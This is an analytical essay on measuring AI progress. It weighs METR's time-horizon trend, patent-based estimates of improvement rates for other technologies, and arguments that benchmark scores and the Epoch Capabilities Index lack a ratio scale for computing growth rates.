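METR's chart has been so influential because people read it as a forecast of what AI will do in ordinary jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people who share the chart often imply or say that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. The article also quotes the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, calling METR's test the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

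METR warns against reading its chart as a forecast of automation. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check, while most jobs involve other people, unstated requirements and results that can't be scored automatically. The people METR times also come to each task with little background, as a new employee or freelance contractor would. Someone who already knows the project would often finish sooner, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do an experienced employee's day of work.

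In August 2025 METR tested how much the automatic scoring matters. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet real problems from software projects and ran tests that the projects' maintainers had written. The model's solutions passed 38% of the time. Reviewers then examined 15 of its solutions by hand, and METR (2025) reported that none was good enough to add to the project without changes. The model had usually got the core of the program working, but maintainers need more than that. The sample was small and the model is now old, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current systems. But the result shows that automatic tests can pass work that a person would still have to finish.

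The November 2026 update covered work that depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and the staff who scored the designs found none useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports these results, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review. The likely reason for the weak results is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and gets a reward for success. This works well for coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but less well for choosing a research direction, where the answer may take months to appear or may never be clear.

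AI's judgement has also improved. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Two verbal grades are not enough to calculate a growth rate, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish. METR has also found exponential growth in several fields outside software, though the horizons differed widely between fields. AI may therefore be improving as quickly at other kinds of work, even where it is currently much less capable, but there is least evidence for the work that is hardest to check.

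Another way to study real work is to measure how much human time a better model saves. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The study covered only one task, which probably suited AI because its result was easy to measure. Still, hours saved are closer to what an employer would notice than time horizons are.

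AI developers have begun to publish internal figures. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), states that people still set priorities and judge results. Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours required at least one human intervention.

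OpenAI returned to the subject that November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to Newsroom America, the company reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check.

The most detailed criticism of the chart so far is *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam (2026). Naam compares 80% time horizons on METR's test with the new figures from OpenAI and others from Google. METR has not tested every model, so Naam estimated each model's result from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. For the same models, the estimated horizons were 33 times longer than those OpenAI found in its internal work and 41 times longer than Google's.

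Naam also estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models available on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. These larger ratios are less reliable, partly because they compare the best models anywhere with the ones the two companies were using. The 26.7-hour estimate may also be too high. If GPT-6 Astra's working week is a 50% horizon, like METR's earlier headline figures, its 80% horizon would be ten hours on the illustrative curve used above, which is still about 50 times OpenAI's internal figure.

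A large gap does not by itself show that AI is improving slowly. If the horizon on real work were always 33 times shorter than on METR's test, it would grow at the same rate. With one doubling every 3.6 months, it would lag by about a year and a half. A supporter of the chart could accept Naam's ratios and still argue that AI is improving faster than any earlier technology.

Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. This finding is harder to answer in the same way. If the slower growth continued, k for real work would be well below 2.3, and much of the case for an unprecedented rate would apply only to tasks that a program can check. However, the record covers only four months at one company, and employees may have given the models messier tasks as the models improved, which would hold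 down the measured horizon even as ability rose.

Naam responds to three other objections from critics. One is that the Epoch index may be a poor way to estimate time horizons, which would affect the size of the gap. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, in which case the two companies' figures would understate what the best models can do. The third is that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. Even a modest share of impossible tasks would make an 80% success rate hard to reach at any task length, so even a very capable model would have a short 80% horizon. METR avoids much of this problem by timing people on most of its tasks. Having people attempt a sample of the companies' internal tasks in the same way would show how much of the gap comes from the models.

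## The view that AI is fast but within the range already seen

Gene sequencing is only one of the technologies that AI would have to improve faster than to be unprecedented. If many others have improved as quickly as gene sequencing, AI could be improving extremely fast and still be within the range already seen.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, comes close to this position. He calculates that AI's contribution to its own development would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, so he doubts that a runaway acceleration is coming. He still expects "incredibly rapid AI progress by the standards of nearly any other technology", which allows that a few others may have been as fast.

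Naam does not say which technologies those might be. The best evidence comes from a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which measured improvement rates for about 30 technologies and then used patents to estimate rates for more than 1,700.

### Measured rates for 30 technologies

In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (2014, journal version 2016), Magee, Basnet and colleagues collected performance records for 28 technology domains and found that exponential growth fitted all of them well. Barry, Triulzi and Magee list all the improvement rates in *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017). The slowest was 0.031 a year for electric motors, which took 22 years to double their performance. The fastest was 0.651 a year for optical communication, which sends data through glass fibres and took 13 months to double its performance. Half of the domains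 had rates below about 0.15.

Ten domains had rates above 0.3. Eight of these process, store or transmit information or produce medical images, and the other two are light-emitting diodes and an early form of 3D printing. All nine domains that generate, store, transmit or convert energy, from batteries to wind turbines, had rates below 0.15. AI is software that runs on chips, so this evidence is a reason to expect it to improve much faster than most technologies.

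The group later added permanent magnets and hybrid corn, bringing the total to 30 domains. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) describes the data behind the rates. There are 398 observations, with only five in a few domains. Each domain's series covers at least 14 years, and the longest covers 125. The researchers used only record-breaking values and, where a series was long enough, only those after 1976. Most measures divide performance by cost, weight or volume, but some do not, including transistors per chip and computations per second.

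### How patents replace missing measurements

Most technologies have no such record. In MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, Anuraag Singh, who led the later study, said that researchers have rarely if ever measured performance over long periods in some large fields, including software. The 30 measured domains account for less than 15% of US patents. Singh and colleagues therefore looked for a feature of patents that would predict how fast a technology improves.

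Singh and colleagues began by sorting the patents into domains. The US patent office files inventions under its own classification and an international one, which divide technology differently. A patent that falls into a matching pair of classes is likely to belong to the technology they have in common. For example, Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, identify milling machines as the overlap between US class 409 and international class B23C. Singh and colleagues extended this method to the whole patent system and obtained 1,757 domains, which contain 97% of US patents.

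Benson and Magee found no statistically significant relationship between the number of patents in a domain and its improvement rate, so a large number of AI patents would be poor evidence that AI is improving quickly. The average number of times other inventors cited a domain's patents within three years of publication was a much better predictor, explaining about half of the variation in rates.

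Singh and colleagues used an even better predictor, centrality. Patents cite earlier patents, forming a network, and a patent is central if it connects many earlier inventions to many later ones through chains of citations. For each patent in a domain, the researchers calculated how central the patents it cites were a year before the citation. They converted the result to a score between 0 and 1 by comparing it with 1,000 randomly rearranged versions of the network and with other patents from the same year. The domain's score is the average across its patents.

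This probably works because a technology can benefit from progress elsewhere. Supply Side Liberal's *What the Typical Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means* (2021) quotes the journalist Christopher Mims, who reported that better lasers were a main reason microchip circuits shrank. A technology that draws on many widely used inventions has more chances to benefit in this way.

The last step converts centrality into an improvement rate, using the 30 measured domains. In *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020) tested possible predictors by repeatedly fitting a formula to 15 randomly chosen domains and checking how well it predicted the other 15. Centrality was the most reliable predictor and accounted for 64% of the variance in rates. In Triulzi and Magee's figures, each extra 0.1 of centrality raises the estimated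 rate by about 85%.

| Domain | Centrality | Measured k | k estimated from patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milling machines | 0.27 | 0.034 | 0.042 |
| Aircraft | 0.32 | 0.122 | 0.059 |
| Genome sequencing | 0.45 | 0.293 | 0.124 |
| Solar panels | 0.49 | 0.095 | 0.161 |
| Optical communication | 0.62 | 0.651 | 0.375 |
| Transistors per processor chip | 0.65 | 0.363 | 0.436 |
| Electronic computation | 0.78 | 0.33 | 1.02 |

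The estimate is within a factor of two of the measured rate for 21 of the 30 domains. That is accurate enough to tell a fast technology from a slow one, but not to rank two fast ones.

### The spread of estimated rates

The average estimate across the 1,757 domains is 19% a year, and more than 80% of domains are below 25%. Only 201 domains, about one in nine, are above the 36.5% that Singh and colleagues give for integrated circuits. The slowest domain, at about 2%, covers mechanical treatments for removing hair and wrinkles. The 20 fastest are all software, with a top rate of 229%. MIT News reports that the top rate in the published version is 216%, for a domain called "Dynamic information exchange and support systems integrating multiple channels".

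A technology's reputation may not match its place in this list. Mims points out that robotics, at 18.5%, is slightly below the average.

The formula cannot produce a negative rate, although some technologies get worse by the measure people care about. The complexity scientist Doyne Farmer and his group found that nuclear power became more expensive over a period in which the cost of solar power fell by 99.9%. This weakness affects the slowest-improving technologies on the list and has little bearing on AI.

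### What a rate of 229% means

The top rate, 229%, can be read in two ways, and the reading affects how AI compares with past technologies. If it is ordinary yearly growth, performance multiplies by 3.3 each year. If it is the improvement rate k written as a percentage, then k is 2.29 and performance multiplies by 9.9 each year.

Singh and colleagues describe their rates as yearly percentage changes, but their equations use the rate as an exponent, which makes it k. The rates they used for calibration are also values of k. Benson and Magee define the improvement rate as the constant in exponential growth, and Triulzi and Magee obtain it as the slope of a straight line on a logarithmic chart. A formula fitted to values of k will produce estimates of k, so 9.9 is the better reading. The published maximum of 216% would then mean growth by a factor of 8.7 a year.

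MIT News gives two rates of improvement for integrated circuits, 42% in its article and 36.5% under its chart. The gap is about what would result from converting an exponential growth constant, k, into a yearly percentage. A k of 0.365 corresponds to yearly growth of 44%, close to the 41% of Moore's law.

### Where AI would rank

Singh and colleagues list the 50 largest domains, the 20 fastest and the 20 slowest, and none of these is a machine learning domain. Growth rates measured for AI can still be compared with the rates for their domains. METR's time horizon grew a little over threefold a year on its original trend and has grown about tenfold a year since 2024. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year.

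| AI's growth per year | k | If the top rate of 229% is k | If 229% is yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.10 | Among the fastest 201 domains; about half the top rate | 200%, just below the top rate |
| 4 times | 1.39 | Among the fastest 201 domains; about 60% of the top rate | 300%, faster than any domain |
| 10 times | 2.30 | Level with the top rate | 900%, far faster than any domain |

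On the better reading, AI that improves threefold or fourfold a year is in the fastest ninth of technologies but well short of the fastest. Other technologies would be comparably fast, since the patents on electronic computation alone imply a rate of 1.02. Tenfold annual growth would match the highest estimate in the preprint and slightly exceed the highest in the published version. This comparison is the strongest support for the view that AI is fast but not unprecedented.

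The comparison is rough. Training compute measures effort, and the time horizon doesn't account for cost, whereas nine of the 30 MIT measures do. The tenfold figure also covers only about two years of AI progress, while the MIT group calibrated its formula on averages that usually cover decades. A technology's best two years will nearly always look fast compared with another's long-run average, so METR's original six-year trend is fairer to use.

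### How reliable the software estimates are

The highest rate in the calibration data is 0.651, so every estimate above that is an extrapolation. The top estimate for the software domains, 2.29, is three and a half times that, and nobody has measured such a rate in any of them. Testing the formula on half of the 30 domains at a time shows that it works within the measured range, but not whether it works beyond that range.

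This is a serious problem because the formula is steep. An estimate of 2.29 requires an average centrality of about 0.91. Of the 30 measured domains, only electronic computation scored above 0.68, and there the formula gave a rate of 1.02, three times the measured rate. Part of the error may lie in the measurement, because MIT's series for computation goes back to 1943 and measures only speed. Nordhaus found a rate of 0.64 for computing power per dollar from 1980 to 2006, but the formula's estimate is still 1.6 times that.

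Errors this large would change AI's ranking. If the formula overstated the fastest software domain's rate by the same factor of three, the real rate would be about 0.74, and AI would be ahead of every domain even if it improved only threefold a year. If the formula overstated the rate by a factor of 1.6, the real rate would be about 1.4. AI would then match the fastest domain if it improved fourfold a year and be far ahead if it improved tenfold.

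The formula can also underestimate rates of improvement. Its estimate for optical communication, the fastest of the measured domains, was little more than half the true rate. For genome sequencing it gave 0.124, but the measured rate up to 2004 was 0.293 and the average from 2001 to 2022 was 0.58. Some domains with modest estimates may therefore be improving much faster than those estimates suggest, and the list could be missing technologies that improved as quickly as AI.

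*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, provides a rough check on the software rates. Grace found that in six areas of algorithms research, better algorithms had typically contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware. If hardware improves at Nordhaus's rate of 0.64, and the percentages apply to growth rates, algorithms add 0.32 to 0.64. A program that benefits from both would improve at about 1.0 to 1.3, or roughly three- to fourfold a year. This makes estimates of around 1 for software believable. It does not support 2.29, although six areas are too few to rule out that some kinds of software improve that quickly.

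Patents also have limits as evidence. Companies keep some inventions secret and cannot patent others, and patenting habits change. Barry and colleagues found such a change in hybrid corn, whose yields rose by 1.2 to 2.4% a year in field tests. Their prediction from patents filed before 2008 was within that range, at 1.5%. When they included later patents, the prediction no longer matched the field tests, because companies had begun to patent corn differently. A similar change in software would be harder to notice, since there are no field tests to compare with the estimates.

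The patent data also stop in 2015, before the large language models whose progress is now in dispute. This may not matter much for an established technology, since Benson and Magee found that their best predictors still worked when they left out up to 12 years of recent patents. But a machine learning domain built from these data would mostly cover older methods, so even a good estimate for it would be weak evidence about current AI.

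Supply Side Liberal recommends taking the estimates "with a grain of salt" and suggests testing them by measuring progress in detail in some randomly chosen domains. A study of the fastest domains would be more useful here, because the argument about AI depends on them. Until someone does one, the fastest measured rates are a safer standard. METR's original trend, with a k of 1.19, is nearly twice the highest rate in the MIT data. Gene sequencing improved faster than METR's trend during its best four years, so AI's pace has a brief precedent even among measured rates.

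There is also evidence that the rates change over time. Benson and Magee (2018), in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making*, treat each domain's rate as roughly constant, so a single number can describe it. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* tests that assumption on six series, five of which begin in the nineteenth century. In all six, the data were inconsistent with a constant rate and consistent with shortening doubling times. The recent drop in the time horizon's doubling time, from seven months to about four, would then be normal for an information technology. Averages over several decades would also hide faster periods, so other information technologies may at times have come closer to AI's current pace than the MIT rates suggest.

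## The view that AI capability has no scale on which to measure a rate

Both previous views assume that a number such as the time horizon can measure AI the way light per dollar measures lamps. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that no such number exists. Tests can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. If Lewis is right, a k of 1.19 or 2.3 describes progress on a test rather than in AI, and there is no rate of AI improvement to compare with those of gene sequencing or transistors.

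### Order, intervals and ratios

Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale, which gives the order of the runners but not the gaps between them. The winner may have finished a second ahead of the runner-up, who may have finished a minute ahead of everyone else.

Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, on which equal steps mean equal amounts. Going from 10°C to 20°C is the same amount of warming as going from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water. Measured from absolute zero, 20°C is 3.5% hotter than 10°C (293 kelvin compared with 283). The Kelvin scale has a true zero, as length and mass do, so it is a ratio scale, on which "twice as much" is meaningful.

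The improvement rate k describes repeated multiplication, so it needs a ratio scale. An interval scale supports only a rate in points per year, though that is enough to show whether progress is speeding up. An ordinal scale supports neither rate. Suppose three models were released a year apart, and it is known only that each was better than the last. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 would describe them correctly, but so would 1, 2 and 10 or 1, 9 and 10. Progress could be steady, accelerating or slowing down.

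Some tests of people give ratios of ability. Someone who takes twice as long as a professional sprinter to run 100 metres is about half as fast. Speed also helps in football, but a player who runs 10% faster is not a 10% better footballer. Lewis thinks AI test scores are like a footballer's speed, in that they are related to ability but nobody knows how to convert them into a measure of it.

### Benchmark percentages

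The best average score on METR's original tasks was 40% in November 2023, 53% a year later and 75% in November 2025, according to data in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The yearly gains were 13 and 22 percentage points. These figures are on a ratio scale as a record of test results, but they would measure ability on such a scale only if every task were an equal step in ability, which test designers cannot ensure. If 60 of the 300 problems in a maths test can be solved with the same technique, a model that learns it gains 20 percentage points at once.

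Scores also have a minimum and a maximum, so two models can both score zero on a hard test, or both get nearly everything right on an easy one, even though one is much better. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score close to the maximum.

The effect on yearly gains can be large. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the curves along which expected scores rise with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) on two equally difficult benchmarks, ARC-AGI (a set of visual puzzles) and WeirdML (a set of unusual machine learning tasks). The table applies those curves to an imaginary series of models that gains 14 ECI points every year, close to the recent trend.

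| Year | ECI | Expected ARC-AGI score | Expected WeirdML score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 117 | 0.3% | 10% |
| 1 | 131 | 5% | 25% |
| 2 | 145 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 159 | 95% | 75% |
| 4 | 173 | 99.7% | 90% |

Someone who followed only ARC-AGI would see gains of 5, 45, 45 and 5 percentage points, and might report a breakthrough followed by a stall. On WeirdML, the same models would seem to improve fairly steadily. Scores on ARC-AGI rise from 20% to 80% over about 13 ECI points, or less than a year at this pace, while the same rise on WeirdML takes about 35 points, or two and a half years.

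Some other measures have natural units but face the same difficulty. In chess's Elo system, a 100-point lead gives about a 64% chance of winning at any level of play. Developers rate AI models in a similar way, for example by asking users which of two answers they prefer. Such ratings measure the odds of winning very well. But the best chess programs never lose to a person, and Lewis doubts that this makes them infinitely better at chess. A model's error in predicting the next word is also a real quantity. Lewis compares it with reaction time in people, which is somewhat related to intelligence, although someone who reacts twice as fast is not twice as clever.

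### How the ECI is built

Epoch designed the ECI to get round saturation by joining many benchmarks into one scale. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and uses the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. The symbol σ stands for the logistic curve that METR also uses, which here gives a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

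A computer estimates C, D and α together by searching for the values that best reproduce all the known benchmark scores. Models tested on both an easy and a hard benchmark make it possible to compare models tested on only one of them. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

The zero and unit size of the ECI scale are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark to zero, which gave GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. The published index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. That is 16% above GPT-5 on the published scale but would be about 38% above it on Ho and colleagues' scale. An improvement rate k calculated from ECI scores would therefore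 depend on where Epoch put the zero.

A rate in points per year does not have this problem. Epoch found that the best score rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year from then until December 2025. In September 2026 it put the rate over the previous two years at about 14 points a year. GPT-6 Astra held the previous record with a score of 169, and Fable 5.2 scored above the pre-Astra trend.

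These rates mean something only if every point is worth the same. Epoch AI's *FAQ* claims that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that the equal steps come from the choice of curve. On the logistic curve, raising a score from 50% to 73% takes the same gain in capability as raising it from 88% to 95%. On a straight line that levelled off at 0 and 100%, the first gain would be more than three times the second. Ho and colleagues tried such a line, and it fitted the scores about as well as the logistic curve did (R² of 0.868 against 0.864), so the data can't settle which steps are equal.

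As Lewis accepts, changing the curve would move individual models but not alter the broad picture much. The larger worry is that the method fits every benchmark with the same basic curve, which it can only shift and stretch. Without that assumption, the scores would only rank the models.

There is some evidence that ECI steps don't match people's impressions. Ho and colleagues estimate that the advance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 may have been twice as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, yet many users found it less impressive. They suggested that people had got used to the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or that there were too few scores for the early models. Without an independent measure of the two advances, nobody can check whether the users' impressions or the index was wrong.

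Benchmark ceilings are a problem even for a combined index. On the logistic curve, a score of 100% would require infinite capability, so Epoch enters it as 99.9%. With ARC-AGI's slope, 99.9% corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.99% would correspond to 44 points above. The effect on a model's final index value should be smaller, because the index uses all of the model's scores. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a statistical method that Epoch adopted for the index. Shortly afterward, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reported that the results depended on the value substituted for 100%.

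### A straight line or an exponential

On a chart, the ECI rises in a nearly straight line, while the time horizon curves steeply upwards. Lewis argues that the two measures show the same progress on different scales. In Epoch's copy of METR's results, the logarithm of the time horizon rises almost linearly with the share of METR's tasks that a model completes, and each gain of about six percentage points doubles the horizon.

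| Model | Released | Average score | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 36% | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 48% | 19 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 56% | 39 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 70% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 75% | 4 hours 49 minutes |

Over this period the score roughly doubled while the horizon grew 54-fold, so an analyst could use the same test results to report either modest gains or explosive growth.

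The reason is that METR's formula can be rewritten in the same form as Epoch's:

P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

The logarithm of the model's horizon, h, replaces capability, and the logarithm of the time a person needs, t, replaces difficulty. Ho and colleagues found that the ECI and the logarithm of the horizon rise together, with one predicting the other at an R² of 0.85. Epoch estimates that five ECI points correspond to about one doubling of the horizon. At a steady 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's own figure.

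METR measured the difficulty of its tasks by timing people, so it did not simply assume exponential growth. Lewis explains the exponential growth by proposing that the time people need grows exponentially with difficulty. Someone without the training might need weeks with a textbook to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics answers quickly, but few people would call the student hundreds of times better at mathematics. Research on human test-takers supports this explanation, because researchers usually model a difference in ability as multiplying the time a person takes. METR also found that software engineers who maintained its own code did tasks from that code about ten times faster than the people it had hired to time. If Lewis is right, the growth is exponential because of how long people take on harder tasks, and AI's ability may be rising in a straight line.

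Lewis uses two versions of Claude to show what follows from treating every extra minute of horizon as an equal amount of ability. Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. On that assumption, the step between them was worth 426 minutes, more than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the same step was 1.3 doublings, about a tenth of the roughly 13 doublings between GPT-2, released in 2019, and Opus 4.5.

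The example is a little extreme, as Lewis admits. Opus 4.6 was above the trend, and measurements of such long horizons are uncertain. Measured by the 80% horizon, the step to Opus 4.6 was only 40% as large as all earlier progress. But the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 was also larger than all earlier progress, on both horizons.

Any quantity that grows exponentially will produce such comparisons. Each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip adds more transistors than all the earlier doublings combined. This does not seem absurd, because people do not assume that a chip with twice as many transistors is twice as good. The Opus example is therefore a good argument against using minutes as units of ability, but a weaker one against using the time horizon as a figure of merit, as long as people report its growth as growth in task length.

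### Whether progress sped up in 2024

The ECI and the time horizon both began to rise faster in 2024, and researchers have treated each as support for the other. Lewis suggests that both may have the same fault. Around that time, developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Researchers also introduced many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit those models. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, so the same improvement in a model raises its score more.

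METR's collection also combines two kinds of tasks. About the shortest quarter are single steps in software work, and most of the others require many steps. If a model's success rate on a single step rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing 20 steps in a row rises from 12% to 36%. A steady improvement in single steps could therefore look like an acceleration once the score depends mainly on the longer tasks.

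The join can also lower a model's estimated ability when the model does better, which a measure of ability should not do. If someone edits the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it failed, its estimated 50% horizon falls by about a quarter. The added successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it passes through 50% at a shorter task length.

Epoch tested the acceleration in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which compares how well different curves predicted later results on four measures. It found strong evidence of faster progress on the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best fit usually had separate lines for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Epoch also repeated the analysis using the best score available on each day, so that more frequent releases would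 not be mistaken for faster progress.

The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch attributes this to WeirdML allowing only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained their models for. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. Lewis thinks the exception fits the theory of a measurement fault, because WeirdML is a single test with a shallow slope and no join between old and new benchmarks. The mathematics index has such a join, because its only benchmark from before 2024 has a slope 30 to 40% lower than the others.

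Neither side has proved its case. Lewis calls the evidence for a fault "far from conclusive", since steeper benchmarks would also appear if Epoch's method worked properly and accounted for them. When Ho and colleagues tried the method for detecting accelerations on synthetic data that had none, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. Researchers could test Lewis's idea by giving old and new models the same set of tasks, all of one kind and covering a wide range of difficulty.

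The dispute matters more for whether AI's current rate of improvement is new than for what that rate is. If Lewis is right, progress before 2024 was faster than it looked, but the horizon on METR's longer tasks would still have doubled about every four months since then.

### Replies to the argument

Supporters of the time horizon can answer that time is a real quantity with a true zero. An hour is the same length whether a task is easy or hard, and employers pay for labour by the hour. This is a good reason to prefer hours to ECI points, though Lewis concedes that treating time as the real unit of ability is partly a matter of taste. However, the length of a task depends on who does it, so a two-hour task could take a stronger person one hour and a weaker person four. Time horizons are also only loosely related to useful work. While they grew from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026,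 the effect of AI on programmers in METR's studies went from a slowdown of about 20% to a speedup of about 20%, with many caveats.

Another reply is that separate measures agree. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, one reader compared AI benchmarks with intelligence tests, where scores on different parts also tend to rise and fall together. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates horizons from a different benchmark and finds that a single curve fits the results well. Lewis accepts that such agreement shows that some models are more capable than others in a general sense. But measures can rank models in exactly the same order and still differ on the size of every gap between them. METR's and Epoch's formulas also use the same S-shaped curve, so some of the agreement between their trends may come from the method.

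Several readers objected that ability has many dimensions, so no single line could represent it. One reader asked whether any measure of AI had failed to improve, arguing that if everything is going up, the exact shape of the curve matters little for most purposes. Another gave prose writing as an example, and thought that AI's grammar and vocabulary had improved but its writing had not.

Some researchers have tried to measure the dimensions separately. The *ADELE technical blog* describes rating test questions on 18 kinds of demand. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the ECI's single number with four and adds estimates for people. It finds that models have surpassed every group of people on scientific knowledge, while human experts still lead on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Separate scales can show where AI is strong, but measuring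 a rate on any of them still requires that its steps be equal.

Many useful claims about AI progress require only dates and the order of models by ability. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 stayed at the top of the ECI for a record length of time. Stretching or squeezing the scale would not change that, as long as the models stayed in the same order. One developer's lag behind another can also be measured this way, as the time since the leader first reached the follower's current score. Measuring how much the price of matching an earlier model has fallen requires only one judgement about ability, that the new model is at least as good. Price has the ratio scale that ability lacks, so falling prices are a safer basis for calculating k than rising scores.

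### Money as a measure

Lewis considers money the least bad measure of AI as a whole. The amount people will pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is. Money also has a true zero, and economic results such as doubled unemployment would matter in themselves, unlike an ECI of 300. But economic effects arrive late and depend on much besides the models. Lewis notes that AI companies' revenue has grown roughly exponentially, while effects on employment remain hard to find.

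A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed that revenue was a "pretty nice number" and claimed that nearly everyone who works on the other measures accepts Lewis's criticism. Although revenue has a true ratio scale, its trend isn't necessarily safe to extend. The same reader noted that, if the current trend continued, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

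A model's revenue also depends on its competitors. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. A leading model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks and fell by 96% in its first year. The model had not changed, and newer models from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share. The half-life of a model's share was nine weeks in programming and seven months in role-play, and there was no decline in translation.

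Total spending avoids this problem but, like the spread of mobile phones, it measures adoption rather than improvement. Revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold over a typical leading model's first year, which gives k = 2.5, slightly above the rate METR reported for the time horizon in November 2026. Much of that growth could come from new customers and heavier use.

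## Which measures can be compared across technologies

Researchers had trouble choosing units for measuring technology long before anyone tried to rate AI. Farmer and Lafond forecast the costs of 53 technologies in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) and found it hard to choose units that kept the same meaning over time. Electricity is one of the better cases because a kilowatt-hour never changes, although making power stations cleaner and safer has added to their costs. Television sets are a bad case because the data record their price but not their dramatic improvement in quality. Dropping every questionable series would have left Farmer and Lafond with little data.

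Even with perfect units, an analyst can describe the same progress with several equally sound quantities that grow at different rates.

### How an exponent changes the rate

Suppose performance Q grows exponentially at a rate k, and someone prefers to measure Q raised to a power p. Then

Qᵖ = (Q₀ · exp(kt))ᵖ = Q₀ᵖ · exp(pkt)

If a measure grows exponentially at rate k, raising it to the power p gives a measure that changes exponentially at rate p times k. Squaring a measure therefore doubles its improvement rate, and taking the square root halves it. With p = −1 only the sign changes, so dollars per watt fall at the same exponential rate as watts per dollar rise.

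Halving the width of the lines on a chip lets four times as many transistors fit into the same area, because each transistor becomes both shorter and narrower. If shrinking is the only change, a density that doubles every two years (k = 0.35) and a line width that halves every four years (k = 0.17) describe the same progress. Basnet and Magee add that smaller transistors also switch faster, so computations per second in a given volume rise with the cube of the reduction in width. On that measure, the same shrinkage gives k = 0.52, a doubling every 16 months.

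Aircraft show the same effect. Doubling an aircraft's speed quadruples its kinetic energy per kilogram, so the speed record's average rate of 0.059 becomes 0.118 for kinetic energy. Barry and colleagues give the MIT group's rate for air transport as 12.2% a year, which is also about twice the rate for speed. The choice of measure alone can produce a gap of that size.

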